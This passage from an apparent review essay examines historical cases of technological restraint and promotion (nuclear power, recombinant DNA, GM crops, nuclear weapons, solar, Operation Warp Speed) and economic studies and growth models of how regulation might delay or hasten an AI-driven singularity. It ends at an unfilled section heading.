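It is harder to establish how much of the American cost increase came from safety rules. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, divided the cost of one standard plant into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, although the reactor design stayed the same. A growing regulatory burden could produce this pattern, but so could poor management.

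Researchers modelled the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a nuclear reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute about 30% of the increase to safety inspections and similar interference with work on site. They attribute the rest mainly to design changes and falling productivity that no rule had required. In one survey, workers blamed missing tools and materials for 27% of their unproductive time. Safety concerns also influenced some of the design changes, so 30% is not the full effect of regulation. The building's direct cost was only 3–4% of a plant's total, so the figure does not apply to whole plants, although the Institute for Progress cites it as a minimum for plant costs in general.

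The institute also cites a 1980 study which found that new rules raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) goes furthest, attributing the entire tenfold rise in American costs to safety oversight, but none of the detailed breakdowns supports that.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island explains less of the rise in American reactor costs and cancellations than people often assume. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports from the data of Lovering and colleagues that reactors under construction at the time cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones. But costs had already nearly tripled, rising by 190%, among reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident, according to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*. Koomey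 and colleagues report that 40% of American cancellations also came before the accident. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large projects harder to finance.

The American slowdown has lasted about fifty years, and the federal government is now trying to end it. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* describes a resulting rule that lets applicants reuse evidence from government demonstration reactors. Another rule, published in November 2026, sets deadlines for licensing hearings, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. Faster licensing will not bring back lost skills, so a slowdown can outlast the rules that caused it. The two reactors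 at Vogtle in Georgia cost about $35 billion, partly because, according to Pielke, a thirty-year gap in construction had left the workforce inexperienced.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1973 biologists learned to insert DNA from other species into bacteria. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would give them genes from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. No law backed the request, but no one is known to have defied it.

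The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, including using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made such precautions a condition of its grants in 1976. Congress considered several bills but passed none. As experiments continued without causing harm, the NIH relaxed its rules from 1978.

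The scientists risked losing credit for the postponed experiments to rivals. But the pause was brief, and hardly any companies yet depended on the work. Genentech, the first firm built on the method, opened in 1976 and had bacteria producing human insulin within about two years. Any delay caused by the pause was almost certainly no longer than a year. Berg wrote in *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008) that a similar agreement would be much harder to reach once many of the scientists worked for private companies.

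### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European restraint on genetically modified crops has lasted much longer. The European Union approved an insect-resistant maize in 1997, shortly after the "mad cow disease" scandal damaged trust in food regulators. Environmental groups campaigned against the crops, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own products. In 1999 five governments announced they would block new approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing, and the EU approved no modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

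The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the European Union had unduly delayed approving genetically modified crops. Approvals had resumed by then, but European farmers still grew very small amounts of these crops. A 2015 law let each member country ban their cultivation without showing that they were dangerous, and 17 of the 28 members used it. Only one modified crop, a type of maize, is still grown commercially, mostly in Spain. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the rules.

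Farmers had a real but moderate incentive to grow genetically modified crops. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) found that the crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average. The gains were larger in developing countries, and European farmers suffer less from some of the pests the crops are designed to resist.

Even so, Europe did not stop the technology. Farmers elsewhere planted about 190 million hectares of modified crops in 2019, and European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported modified soya every year. Because of policy, a prediction that modified maize would fill French fields by 2010 would have been badly wrong, but a prediction that it would be a major crop somewhere would have been right. The second prediction is the closer comparison for a singularity, which needs to happen in only one place.

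### Nuclear weapons

Many governments have believed that nuclear weapons could decide whether their countries survived, so the incentive to acquire them was far stronger than any incentive in agriculture. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

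The United States and the Soviet Union did much of the work of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, largely in their own interest. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb accept inspections and promise not to acquire it, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. After India's test in 1974, supplier countries also restricted sales of equipment that could produce bomb material. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany, which reduced their need for their own weapons. It also threatened allies. In 1976, South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after American officials made clear that the purchase would endanger the alliance. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

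The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine does not measure what these policies achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen if diplomacy failed. Several of the countries that worried American officials never began a serious weapons programme. States may also have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they had already decided against the bomb. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this and still found that membership made a weapons programme less likely.

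This restraint has lasted more than half a century, but it has limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons far more than the number of weapons. A 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control failed, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s.

### Solar panels

Private companies had little reason to make solar panels for ordinary electricity in the 1970s, when panels cost more than $100 per watt in today's money. Governments paid for research and bought early panels, first for satellites and later for use on the ground. Japan began subsidising panels on homes in 1994. From 2000, a German law required grid companies to buy solar electricity for twenty years at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the usual price. Chinese companies built factories to supply this market, and by 2019 panels cost less than 40 cents per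 watt.

Gregory Nemet (2006), in *Beyond the learning curve*, attributes 43% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, 30% to more efficient panels and 12% to cheaper silicon. Companies that sold solar cells made only six of the sixteen most important advances in efficiency, while universities made most of the others. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, used the kind of cost model later applied to reactors. They found that research, public and private together, contributed most to the fall between 1980 and 2012, and that after 2001 the savings from larger factories were almost as important. In their view, policies that created demand mattered because they gave companies a reason to do research and to build on a larger scale.

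Neither study had a world without subsidies for comparison, so nobody knows how many years public support saved, but it is hard to see who else would have bought so many panels at the prices of 2000. Support also continued when individual governments withdrew. The United States cut its solar research budget in the 1980s, but Japan and Germany carried on. By the time Germany reduced its guaranteed prices, panels were cheap enough to sell widely without them. One willing government can hasten a technology for everybody, but restraining one requires every capable government to take part.

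### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines launched in May 2020, shows how government support can hasten a technology that everyone already wants. Companies normally wait until trials show that a vaccine works before they build a factory, but the programme paid for factories and ordered doses while the trials were still running. It backed six main candidates based on three different methods, so that it could still succeed if one failed, and its budget grew to about $18 billion. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists had published the genome of the virus. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years.

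Operation Warp Speed probably did more to increase the number of doses than to speed up the first vaccine. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took no development money from the programme, although it had an American order for 100 million doses worth $1.95 billion. Its partner BioNTech had German support. Warp Speed missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021, when manufacturers had released about 64 million.

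Money could speed up the last steps in developing mRNA covid-19 vaccines because earlier research had laid the groundwork. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani and colleagues, 2023) counted at least $337 million of American public spending on the relevant research over some 35 years before the pandemic. Spending $18 billion in 1990 would not have produced the same vaccine in eleven months. In August 2025, despite the vaccines' success, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

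### Four shorter cases

| Technology | Incentive | Who restrained it, and how | How long, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering experiments, such as spraying particles to reflect sunlight | Less global warming, at a small fraction of the cost of the damage | Climate scientists discouraged research; campaigners and indigenous groups opposed outdoor tests | The research taboo weakened after 2006; Harvard abandoned its balloon experiment in 2024, but Britain began funding outdoor tests in 2025 |
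| Human challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose | Faster vaccines | Ethics boards, which the United States established by law in 1974 | Trials remained rare but legal; the first for Covid-19 began in 2021, after vaccines were in use |
| Babies from edited embryos | Preventing inherited disease, and perhaps enhancement | Dozens of countries forbid it; China imprisoned He Jiankui, who had announced edited twins in 2018 | Most bans remain; American start-ups were raising money for research in 2025 |
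| Civil supersonic flight over American land | Shorter journeys | The US aviation regulator banned it in 1973 because of noise | In June 2025 a presidential order told the regulator to repeal the ban |

### What AI Impacts concluded

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has tried to compare such cases systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that somebody could have expected to gain a lot from but gave up because of harm to others or ethical concerns. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that nuclear power would have brought the countries that resisted it $1–10 billion and saved 1,000–10,000 lives a year, and that Covid-19 challenge trials would have brought $1–10 trillion and saved 100,000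 to a million lives in total.

Korzekwa, who drew lessons from the three studies, thinks that social norms can be stronger than large rewards, especially when enforceable rules support them. For example, an energy company that built a reactor in defiance of safety law would lose far more than the fine. He also thinks that scientists have the most influence early on. Climate researchers largely avoided geoengineering until Paul Crutzen, a prominent colleague, published on it in 2006, after which the number of papers rose more than twentyfold. Regulators have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something useful.

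He also concludes that limits on using a technology can slow its development, because builders learn less and costs stop falling. He sees this in nuclear power, where costs in the United States and France fell with experience until about 1970. He is unsure how strong this effect would be for AI, since a company may be able to improve a dangerous system without selling it.

Korzekwa says that he is less confident than his text sounds. He is least sure how strong the incentive was. Society might have gained trillions from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer could not have collected most of that, so it may never have had much incentive. The sums in these studies are losses to society, and the people making the decisions may have given up far less.

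### How far the cases support conclusions about AI

AI Impacts found its cases by searching for technologies that people appeared to have resisted. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because that depends on how many times governments tried. A fuller list would include failures such as the American restrictions on exporting strong encryption. Programmers published the methods anyway, companies lobbied to sell them, and the government gave up most of the restrictions in 2000. Because this case involved software, lists of restraint that omit it are a less reliable guide to AI.

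The same bias affects examples of successful promotion, because people remember Operation Warp Speed and solar panels better than the subsidised projects that produced nothing. Statistical comparisons across many firms can avoid some of this bias, though they usually cover smaller changes.

People also credit laws with effects that prices and customers caused. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the United States banned supersonic passenger flights over land. Concorde could still legally cross the Atlantic, but it burned so much fuel that airlines put only 14 into service. Without the ban, they might have flown a few more. In Europe, supermarkets' refusal to sell genetically modified food would have discouraged farmers from growing it even if governments had not blocked it.

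Most of the restrained technologies did not offer countries a decisive advantage over their rivals. A country without genetically modified maize, for example, pays slightly more for animal feed. Dafoe's argument about competition applies to technologies that help determine who wins, and nuclear weapons are the only clear example among the cases described here.

The best reason to apply these cases to AI is that frontier models currently need large facilities and equipment that inspectors can track. Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear power to carry over better if powerful AI needs them too. The nuclear weapons case also shows that governments can forgo even a weapon they think might save them, if others protect them and inspectors check their neighbours. The temptation to build superhuman AI might also be smaller than it looks. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*,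 argues that people could have nearly all the benefits they want from AI without building superhuman general systems, and proposes a hard limit on the computation used to train a model. Like Grace, he points to technologies that people have declined to pursue, including advanced biological weapons.

Biological weapons are a poor precedent for that proposal. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran a very large programme. Cheating on an AI agreement might be easier to hide because, as Korzekwa notes, a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Thieves can also copy a finished model, unlike a reactor. AI companies, as Maas noted, already have products to sell, unlike the biologists of 1974.

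The most serious objection is that controls on AI may need a much higher rate of success. The danger from reactors grows roughly with their number, so a rule that halves construction roughly halves the danger. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. Nuclear nonproliferation counts as a success because nine states have the weapons instead of the 25 that Kennedy feared. But if one AI system is enough to start an intelligence explosion, a ban that eight countries respect and a ninth breaks only delays the explosion.

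## Measured effects of rules and public funding on innovation

Estimates of what safety rules cost American nuclear power depend on comparing countries that also differ in many other ways, because nobody can observe the same industry without the rules. Economists can sometimes make a better comparison when a rule applies only to firms above a certain size, only after a certain date or only on one side of a border. If the firms on either side of the line are otherwise alike, the rule probably explains any difference in what they do. Economists call this a natural experiment, because the line divides firms into groups roughly as an experimenter would. The method fails if firms can choose their side of the line, or if something else changes at the same place or time.

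Most studies of how rules and public funding affect innovation count patents or new products. A rule can change the amount of innovation, its direction (which technologies people work on) or its location (who does the work, and where). Less innovation would normally delay a singularity. A change in direction could bring it forward or delay it, depending on whether effort shifts towards AI or away from it. A change in location might leave the date unchanged but put a different company or country in the lead.

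### Rules that raise the cost of growing or launching

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and meet several other obligations. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) to measure how such rules affect invention. They matched the tax records of 182,347 firms, most of them small, with the patents those firms filed between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with patents generally rises with firm size, but it drops just below 50 employees and rises more slowly above 50. They argue that successful inventions make firms grow, so firms just below the threshold have less reason to innovate because growth would subject them to the extra obligations.

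Firms with 45 to 49 employees might be unusual for some other reason, so the study also looked at how exporters respond when foreign demand for their products rises, for example because China is buying more cars. Exporters usually file more patents when this happens. Among some 20,000 exporting manufacturers, those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than the others.

Turning this into a national figure takes a model. Above the threshold, patenting rises with firm size at 94.9% of the rate below it. In the model this ratio equals

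(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)),

where τ is the share of profit that the rules in effect take away, and η describes how steeply the cost of research rises as a firm does more of it. Earlier research suggests an η of 1.5 for firms of this size. The exponent is then 2, which makes τ about 2.6%. In the model, a tax of that size on every firm with 50 or more employees reduces French innovation by 5.7% and economic growth from 1.72% to 1.62% a year.

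The drop just below 50 employees is much better established than the 5.7% loss. Half of the simulated estimates lie between 1% and 10.5%. Changing η to 2 gives a loss of 2.9%, and 1.3 gives 9.2%. The calculation also assumes that regulation causes the slower rise above 50 employees, although larger firms might patent less per worker anyway. Aghion and colleagues found no such slowdown in British or American data, which supports the assumption. They did not count the benefits of the rules, such as greater trust between employees and managers.

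Even if the central estimate is right, the effect is small compared with the uncertainty about AI trends. In the earlier example of a capability six doublings away, 5.7% slower progress would delay its arrival from 24 months to about 25.5.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted what companies may do with personal data since 25 May 2018, appears to have had a far larger effect. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared around the time the law took effect. In all, about a third of the available apps left the store, and launches of new ones fell by 47%.

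The apps that left had only about 3% of the market, so their departure probably did users little harm. The apps that were never launched may be a greater loss. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. If developers could tell good ideas from bad ones, higher costs would have led them to drop the bad ones, and this number would hardly have changed. The researchers infer that developers can barely predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters half the attempts also deters nearly half the successes. Using a model of demand, they estimate that users eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

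These results have a serious weakness because the law affected developers everywhere. GDPR covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is. In the following year, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. The paper treats this as evidence of the law's reach, but the same pattern would appear if something else had removed apps everywhere.

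A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests that Google's own cleanup may have been the cause. In 2018 Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store, for the first time on such a scale. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its total after the law, little more than before. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps requesting sensitive data, such as a user's location, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that requested none. But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so the difference doesn't show whether the law or the cleanup was responsible.

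The evidence on launches is better, because they also fell by half on Apple's store, where Google's decisions did not apply. Launches began to fall on both stores in 2017, perhaps because developers anticipated the law, or because the market was filling up. The researchers also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. GDPR clearly led developers to remove some apps, but these answers give little support to a figure as high as a third, although the survey missed developers who had given up altogether.

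### Sharing patents and paying for research

Governments can also increase innovation by giving more people access to a technology or by paying for research. In 1956, the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly whose laboratories invented the transistor, settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents for free. The settlement is a useful precedent for proposals to make a leading AI developer share its technology.

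A new patent cites the earlier ones it builds on, so the citations a patent receives roughly measure how much later invention it leads to. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents owned by other companies. In the first five years, innovation building on Bell's patents rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. The increase lasted, but occurred only outside telecommunications.

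Telephone equipment makers could now use Bell's inventions but had few ways to sell what they made. According to VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, the Bell companies that ran the telephone network would connect only telephones made by Bell's own manufacturing arm. Sharing knowledge did little where one company still controlled something else its competitors needed. An AI company that received a rival's methods but could not buy enough chips would be in a similar position.

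The 1956 settlement also confined Bell largely to telecommunications, so companies in other industries lost a possible competitor when they gained free use of its patents. This may explain part of the increase. Some inventors may also have cited Bell more readily once a citation could no longer prompt a demand for royalties. More importantly for policy, Bell had already made these inventions when it was required to share them, so the comparison cannot show how much research it would have done if it had expected that requirement. If a government repeatedly forced the leading company to share its inventions, companies might no longer be willing to pay for the research needed to lead.

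The largest of these experiments involved public money. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, for work including radar, penicillin and early computers. At the height of the war, the government paid for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) divided the country's patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and compared the clusters by how many of their 1940s patents came from the office's contracts.

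Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in the clusters that later received contracts and those that did not. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters without funding, although the office had existed only during the war. The growth benefited from later federal spending but did not depend on it. New companies started up in these places or moved there, and inventors learned from their neighbours. The growth did not come mainly from the original contractors or from direct improvements to wartime inventions.

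However, officials looked for capable people working on promising technologies, so the contracts were not handed out at random. Officials may have recognised the promise of electronics before it showed in the patent record. Some counties may also have gained only because engineers moved there from other counties. To look for a national effect, Gross and Sampat compared American and foreign patenting in the funded technologies and found that the two diverged sharply after the war. But the war had also destroyed much of German and Japanese industry, so America would probably have pulled ahead somewhat without the contracts.

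### Changes in direction and location

The French rules changed the kind of invention as well as the number. Aghion and colleagues found that patenting drops among firms just below 50 employees, but the drop is barely visible in the most-cited 10% of patents. A small improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 51 is hardly worth the new obligations, but a major one that lets it grow to 80 may be. Allowing for this reduces the estimated national loss of innovation only slightly, to 5.3%.

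When demand for their products rose, firms near the threshold filed more patents for automation, which let them produce more without hiring, and fewer patents of other kinds. A law meant to protect workers thus encouraged inventions that replace them. Employment rules that don't mention AI could similarly increase demand for it, and so speed up the investment that singularity forecasts depend on.

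GDPR had a modest effect in the intended direction. The share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission fell from about half before it to 44% afterwards, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend. The wartime contracts had a much bigger effect, causing a lasting shift in American invention as a whole towards electronics and communications. Like the subsidies for early solar panels, they created an industry that could then grow by itself. AI runs on electronic computers, so if a singularity comes, wartime spending on electronics will probably have made it arrive sooner, though nobody can say by how many years.

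The contracts also changed where invention happened. Middlesex County in Massachusetts was the centre of American radar research. Its electronics patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back briefly, and by 1960 was ten times its pre-war level. The Bell settlement moved work from a monopoly to smaller companies in other industries. GDPR applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer was based, so it did not simply push app development out of Europe. Apps that left the German version of the Play Store also left the versions for countries outside the EU. A rule attached to a large market can therefore affect producers everywhere, whereas European restrictions on growing modified crops left American farmers free to plant them.

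### Applying these results to frontier AI

All four studies compare some firms, products or places with others, so they provide limited evidence about the effects of a worldwide restriction. If inventors leave a regulated firm for an unregulated one, the comparison exaggerates the total loss. If a rule holds back both groups equally, the comparison shows no loss. A natural experiment of this kind could not measure the effect of a limit on AI that applied in every country, because there would be no unregulated group, and studies of GDPR already come close to this problem.

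The rules were also mild compared with a ban. A French firm with 49 employees could hire a fiftieth and pay the extra costs, and a developer could launch an app after seeking legal advice. Economists can estimate how firms respond when costs rise by a few per cent, but they cannot simply scale up those estimates to predict the effect of a ban, which depends on enforcement and evasion. These studies hardly examine either. The wartime programme was a large change, and Gross and Sampat note that most other research on public funding concerns marginal ones. But during the war the government could call on scientists and companies in a way it seldom can in peacetime.

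The French estimates also come mainly from firms with fewer than 100 employees, and many apps are made by one or two people. A compliance cost that persuades such a developer to give up is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on data centres. The French result might still apply to AI in one way. Some AI laws cover only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and smaller developers may stay just below that threshold, as French firms do, but a company at the frontier would have to give up its lead to do the same.

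A fall in the number of products is weak evidence about the speed of progress at the frontier. Half of all new apps could vanish while the best AI models improved as fast as before. The developers of those models might even benefit if the rules drove away smaller competitors and left them more customers and engineers. Patent counts have a similar problem, since they give a minor improvement the same weight as the transistor. Weighting patents by citations corrects for this only partly, and only years later.

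The French and app studies also differ on how rules affect the most valuable work. French firms gave up minor inventions and kept pursuing major ones, which suggests that moderate rules would hardly delay a breakthrough in AI. App developers could not tell in advance which projects would matter, so when they attempted fewer, they lost successes almost in proportion. Which result applies to AI depends on how researchers make progress. If progress comes from a few very large training runs that companies plan years ahead, companies will probably pay to comply with ordinary rules and carry on. If it comes from thousands of small experiments with unpredictable results, a rule that made each experiment slightly more expensive could delay progress at the frontier without stopping any project that looked important at the time.

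## Growth and timeline models that include policy

A singularity requires growth that feeds on itself, and a small change in the strength of that feedback can move the date by decades. This is why a rule that slows innovation by a few per cent can matter, even though it would hardly matter if growth were steady. Economists use models to calculate how far the date would move, but the results depend on several numbers that nobody has measured well.

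### How growth could become infinite

Suppose that world output, Y, grows according to

dY/dt = aY^(1+e),

where a is a constant and e is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^e. If e is zero, the growth rate never changes and output grows exponentially. If e is positive, a richer world grows faster, perhaps because it can pay for more research, and this makes it richer still. If today's growth rate is g, the growth rate after t years is

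g / (1 − e × g × t).

The denominator reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, after 1/(e × g) years. With growth of 3% today, the equation gives these waiting times:

| Feedback (e) | Years until growth reaches 20% | Years until growth reaches 30% | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 30 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 60 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 113 | 120 | 133 |
| 0 | Never | Never | Never |

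Output cannot become infinite, so the last column gives the date by which the equation must have failed. Economists therefore often choose a finite threshold. For example, William Nordhaus defines a singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year, according to *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026).

Policy can change either g or e. The French employment rules described earlier reduced growth by about 5.7% of its usual rate, on the central estimate. A loss of that size would delay a singularity 33 years away by only two years. But weakening the feedback from 0.5 to 0.4 would delay a singularity from 67 years away to 83. If a law prevented all feedback for ten years and then lapsed, output would grow at 3% in the meantime and the singularity would come exactly ten years late.

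Forecasters would struggle to tell these cases apart in time. After ten years, growth would be 3.5% with a feedback of 0.5 and 3.4% with a feedback of 0.4. An ordinary recession would hide that difference, although the two dates are 17 years apart. The feedback can also change. Thorstad recounts that an equation of this kind, fitted to world population in 1960, gave an infinite population in 2026, but population growth then slowed.

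### Three routes to explosive growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI that can replace most human workers would raise growth to 30% a year, and they give three reasons why it might.

Their first is that AI would remove a limit on investment. A company can turn its profits into more machines but not into more people. If AI systems can do people's jobs, investment buys workers as well, including researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

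Y = AK^β,

where A is the level of technology and K includes both machines and AI workers. If doubling K doubles output, β is 1. Technology also improves as the economy spends more on research, though ideas get harder to find. In the American record, 1% more research effort has gone with about 0.32% more productivity in the long run. Growth feeds on itself if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so β has to exceed only 0.68. Without AI workers, β would be about 0.3, and the sum would be far too small.

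Their second reason is that the number of AI workers could grow very fast even if technology stood still. They estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on estimates of how much computing a human brain does. At that price, growth exceeds 30% a year if the world invests at least 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate. A policy that doubled the cost, for example by making chips or electricity more expensive, would raise the investment rate needed for that growth to about 32%. But the cost is very uncertain. If a brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, the world would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast. They expected falling hardware prices to help, since prices were halving about every two and a half years.

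The third reason holds even if AI cannot do every job. Suppose AI makes most tasks almost free, and people move to the fraction f that it cannot do. The rise in output then depends on how easily the automated tasks can substitute for the remaining ones. If substitution is hard, towards the low end of the range that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, output rises by a factor of 1/f². That is a hundredfold rise if people still have to do 10% of tasks.

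Laws could make this rise in output smaller or slower. If professional rules reserved another 10% of tasks for people, output would rise only 25-fold. A hundredfold rise over 17 years would mean average growth of about 30% a year, but if regulators made companies spread the change over 50 years, growth would average less than 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because it assumes an almost unlimited supply of AI. They estimated that all the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

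### Could regulation prevent it?

Regulation is one of nine counterarguments that Erdil and Besiroglu consider, along with shortages of inputs such as land and energy, and a possible preference for human-made goods. They write that governments could slow the economic effect of AI by restricting large training runs, forbidding the use of AI without human supervision in places such as courtrooms and hospitals, or using copyright law to keep training data from developers. They think restrictions on training have become more practical because advanced AI needs so much computing equipment, which is hard to hide.

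This advantage may not last. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every 16 months or every nine months. At those rates, the same result would need about 180 to 10,000 times less computing after ten years. A limit on the size of training runs would have to fall by the same factor to keep blocking the same systems. The human brain shows that intelligence needs little energy in principle, so enforcement might eventually require monitoring very small computers everywhere.

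They also expect governments to want AI too much to restrain it for long. Their precedent is England's attempt between the 1780s and the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament repealed the laws. This is good evidence that technology leaks across borders. But England wanted to keep its machines from rivals while using them itself, so the case is weak evidence about an agreement in which every leading country holds back.

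Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, though it may delay it. They see no convincing reason to expect governments to cooperate for the decades needed to block it, but they do not rule this out. They estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. That estimate is compatible with a delay of twenty or thirty years, which would make most forecasts with specific dates wrong.

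Tom Davidson had been more cautious in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he argued that AI could restore the accelerating economic growth that the world had until about 1900, when higher output stopped leading to faster population growth. He gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if somebody develops sufficiently advanced AI. His forecast therefore does not account for the possibility that a law prevents such AI from being developed.

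### Objections to the growth assumptions

The economist Samuel Hammond replied to both reports in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objecting that such models are very sensitive to returns to scale. Growth eventually fades if returns are slightly below the threshold, but output rises rapidly toward infinity if they are slightly above it. He also doubts that the return on research would stay at 0.32 once the world had an enormous number of AI researchers. If it fell to 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9 instead of 0.68 to pass the threshold, and if it fell to zero, β would have to exceed 1.

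Past research gives some support to this worry. Thorstad reports that a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and companies had to spend far more to keep chips improving. Erdil and Besiroglu already allow for such a decline, since a return of 0.32 means that productivity grows much more slowly than research effort. They disagree with Hammond about whether the decline would get worse when AI did the research.

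Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. Thorstad points out that if engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps but not the rest, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave a tenth of the work to people, but they get a hundredfold increase in output because they assume that the economy can partly replace the slow tasks with fast ones. Without any such substitution, their formula would also give a tenfold increase.

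Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction. He challenges believers in a singularity to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. Time horizons, which have grown exponentially since 2019, are now one candidate. But they measure performance on particular tasks, mostly in software, and Thorstad could reply that a system with twice the time horizon is not twice as intelligent.

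Hammond's most important claim for policy is that present institutions could not survive even a fraction of 30% annual growth, a pace at which the economy would more than double during a three-year planning inquiry. He thinks anyone who predicts such growth is implicitly predicting huge violations of property rights and a change of regime. If he is right, laws that never mention AI might already be enough to prevent explosive growth. But governments can change such laws, and a country that wanted faster growth would have a reason to do so. Hammond expects AI to raise growth a great deal for a time, but doubts that growth could ever stay at 30%.

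The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give institutions a larger role in their "normal technology" view. *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, products and diffusion, much as the RAND review described earlier does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and similar organisations have to satisfy safety rules and reorganise their work.

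In her reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that adoption is slow in such fields and that tests of AI models often fail to measure practical usefulness, but she argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate the effect AI will have. Slow adoption is in any case a better reason to doubt an early economic singularity than to doubt an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside an AI company.

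### If progress depends on computing power

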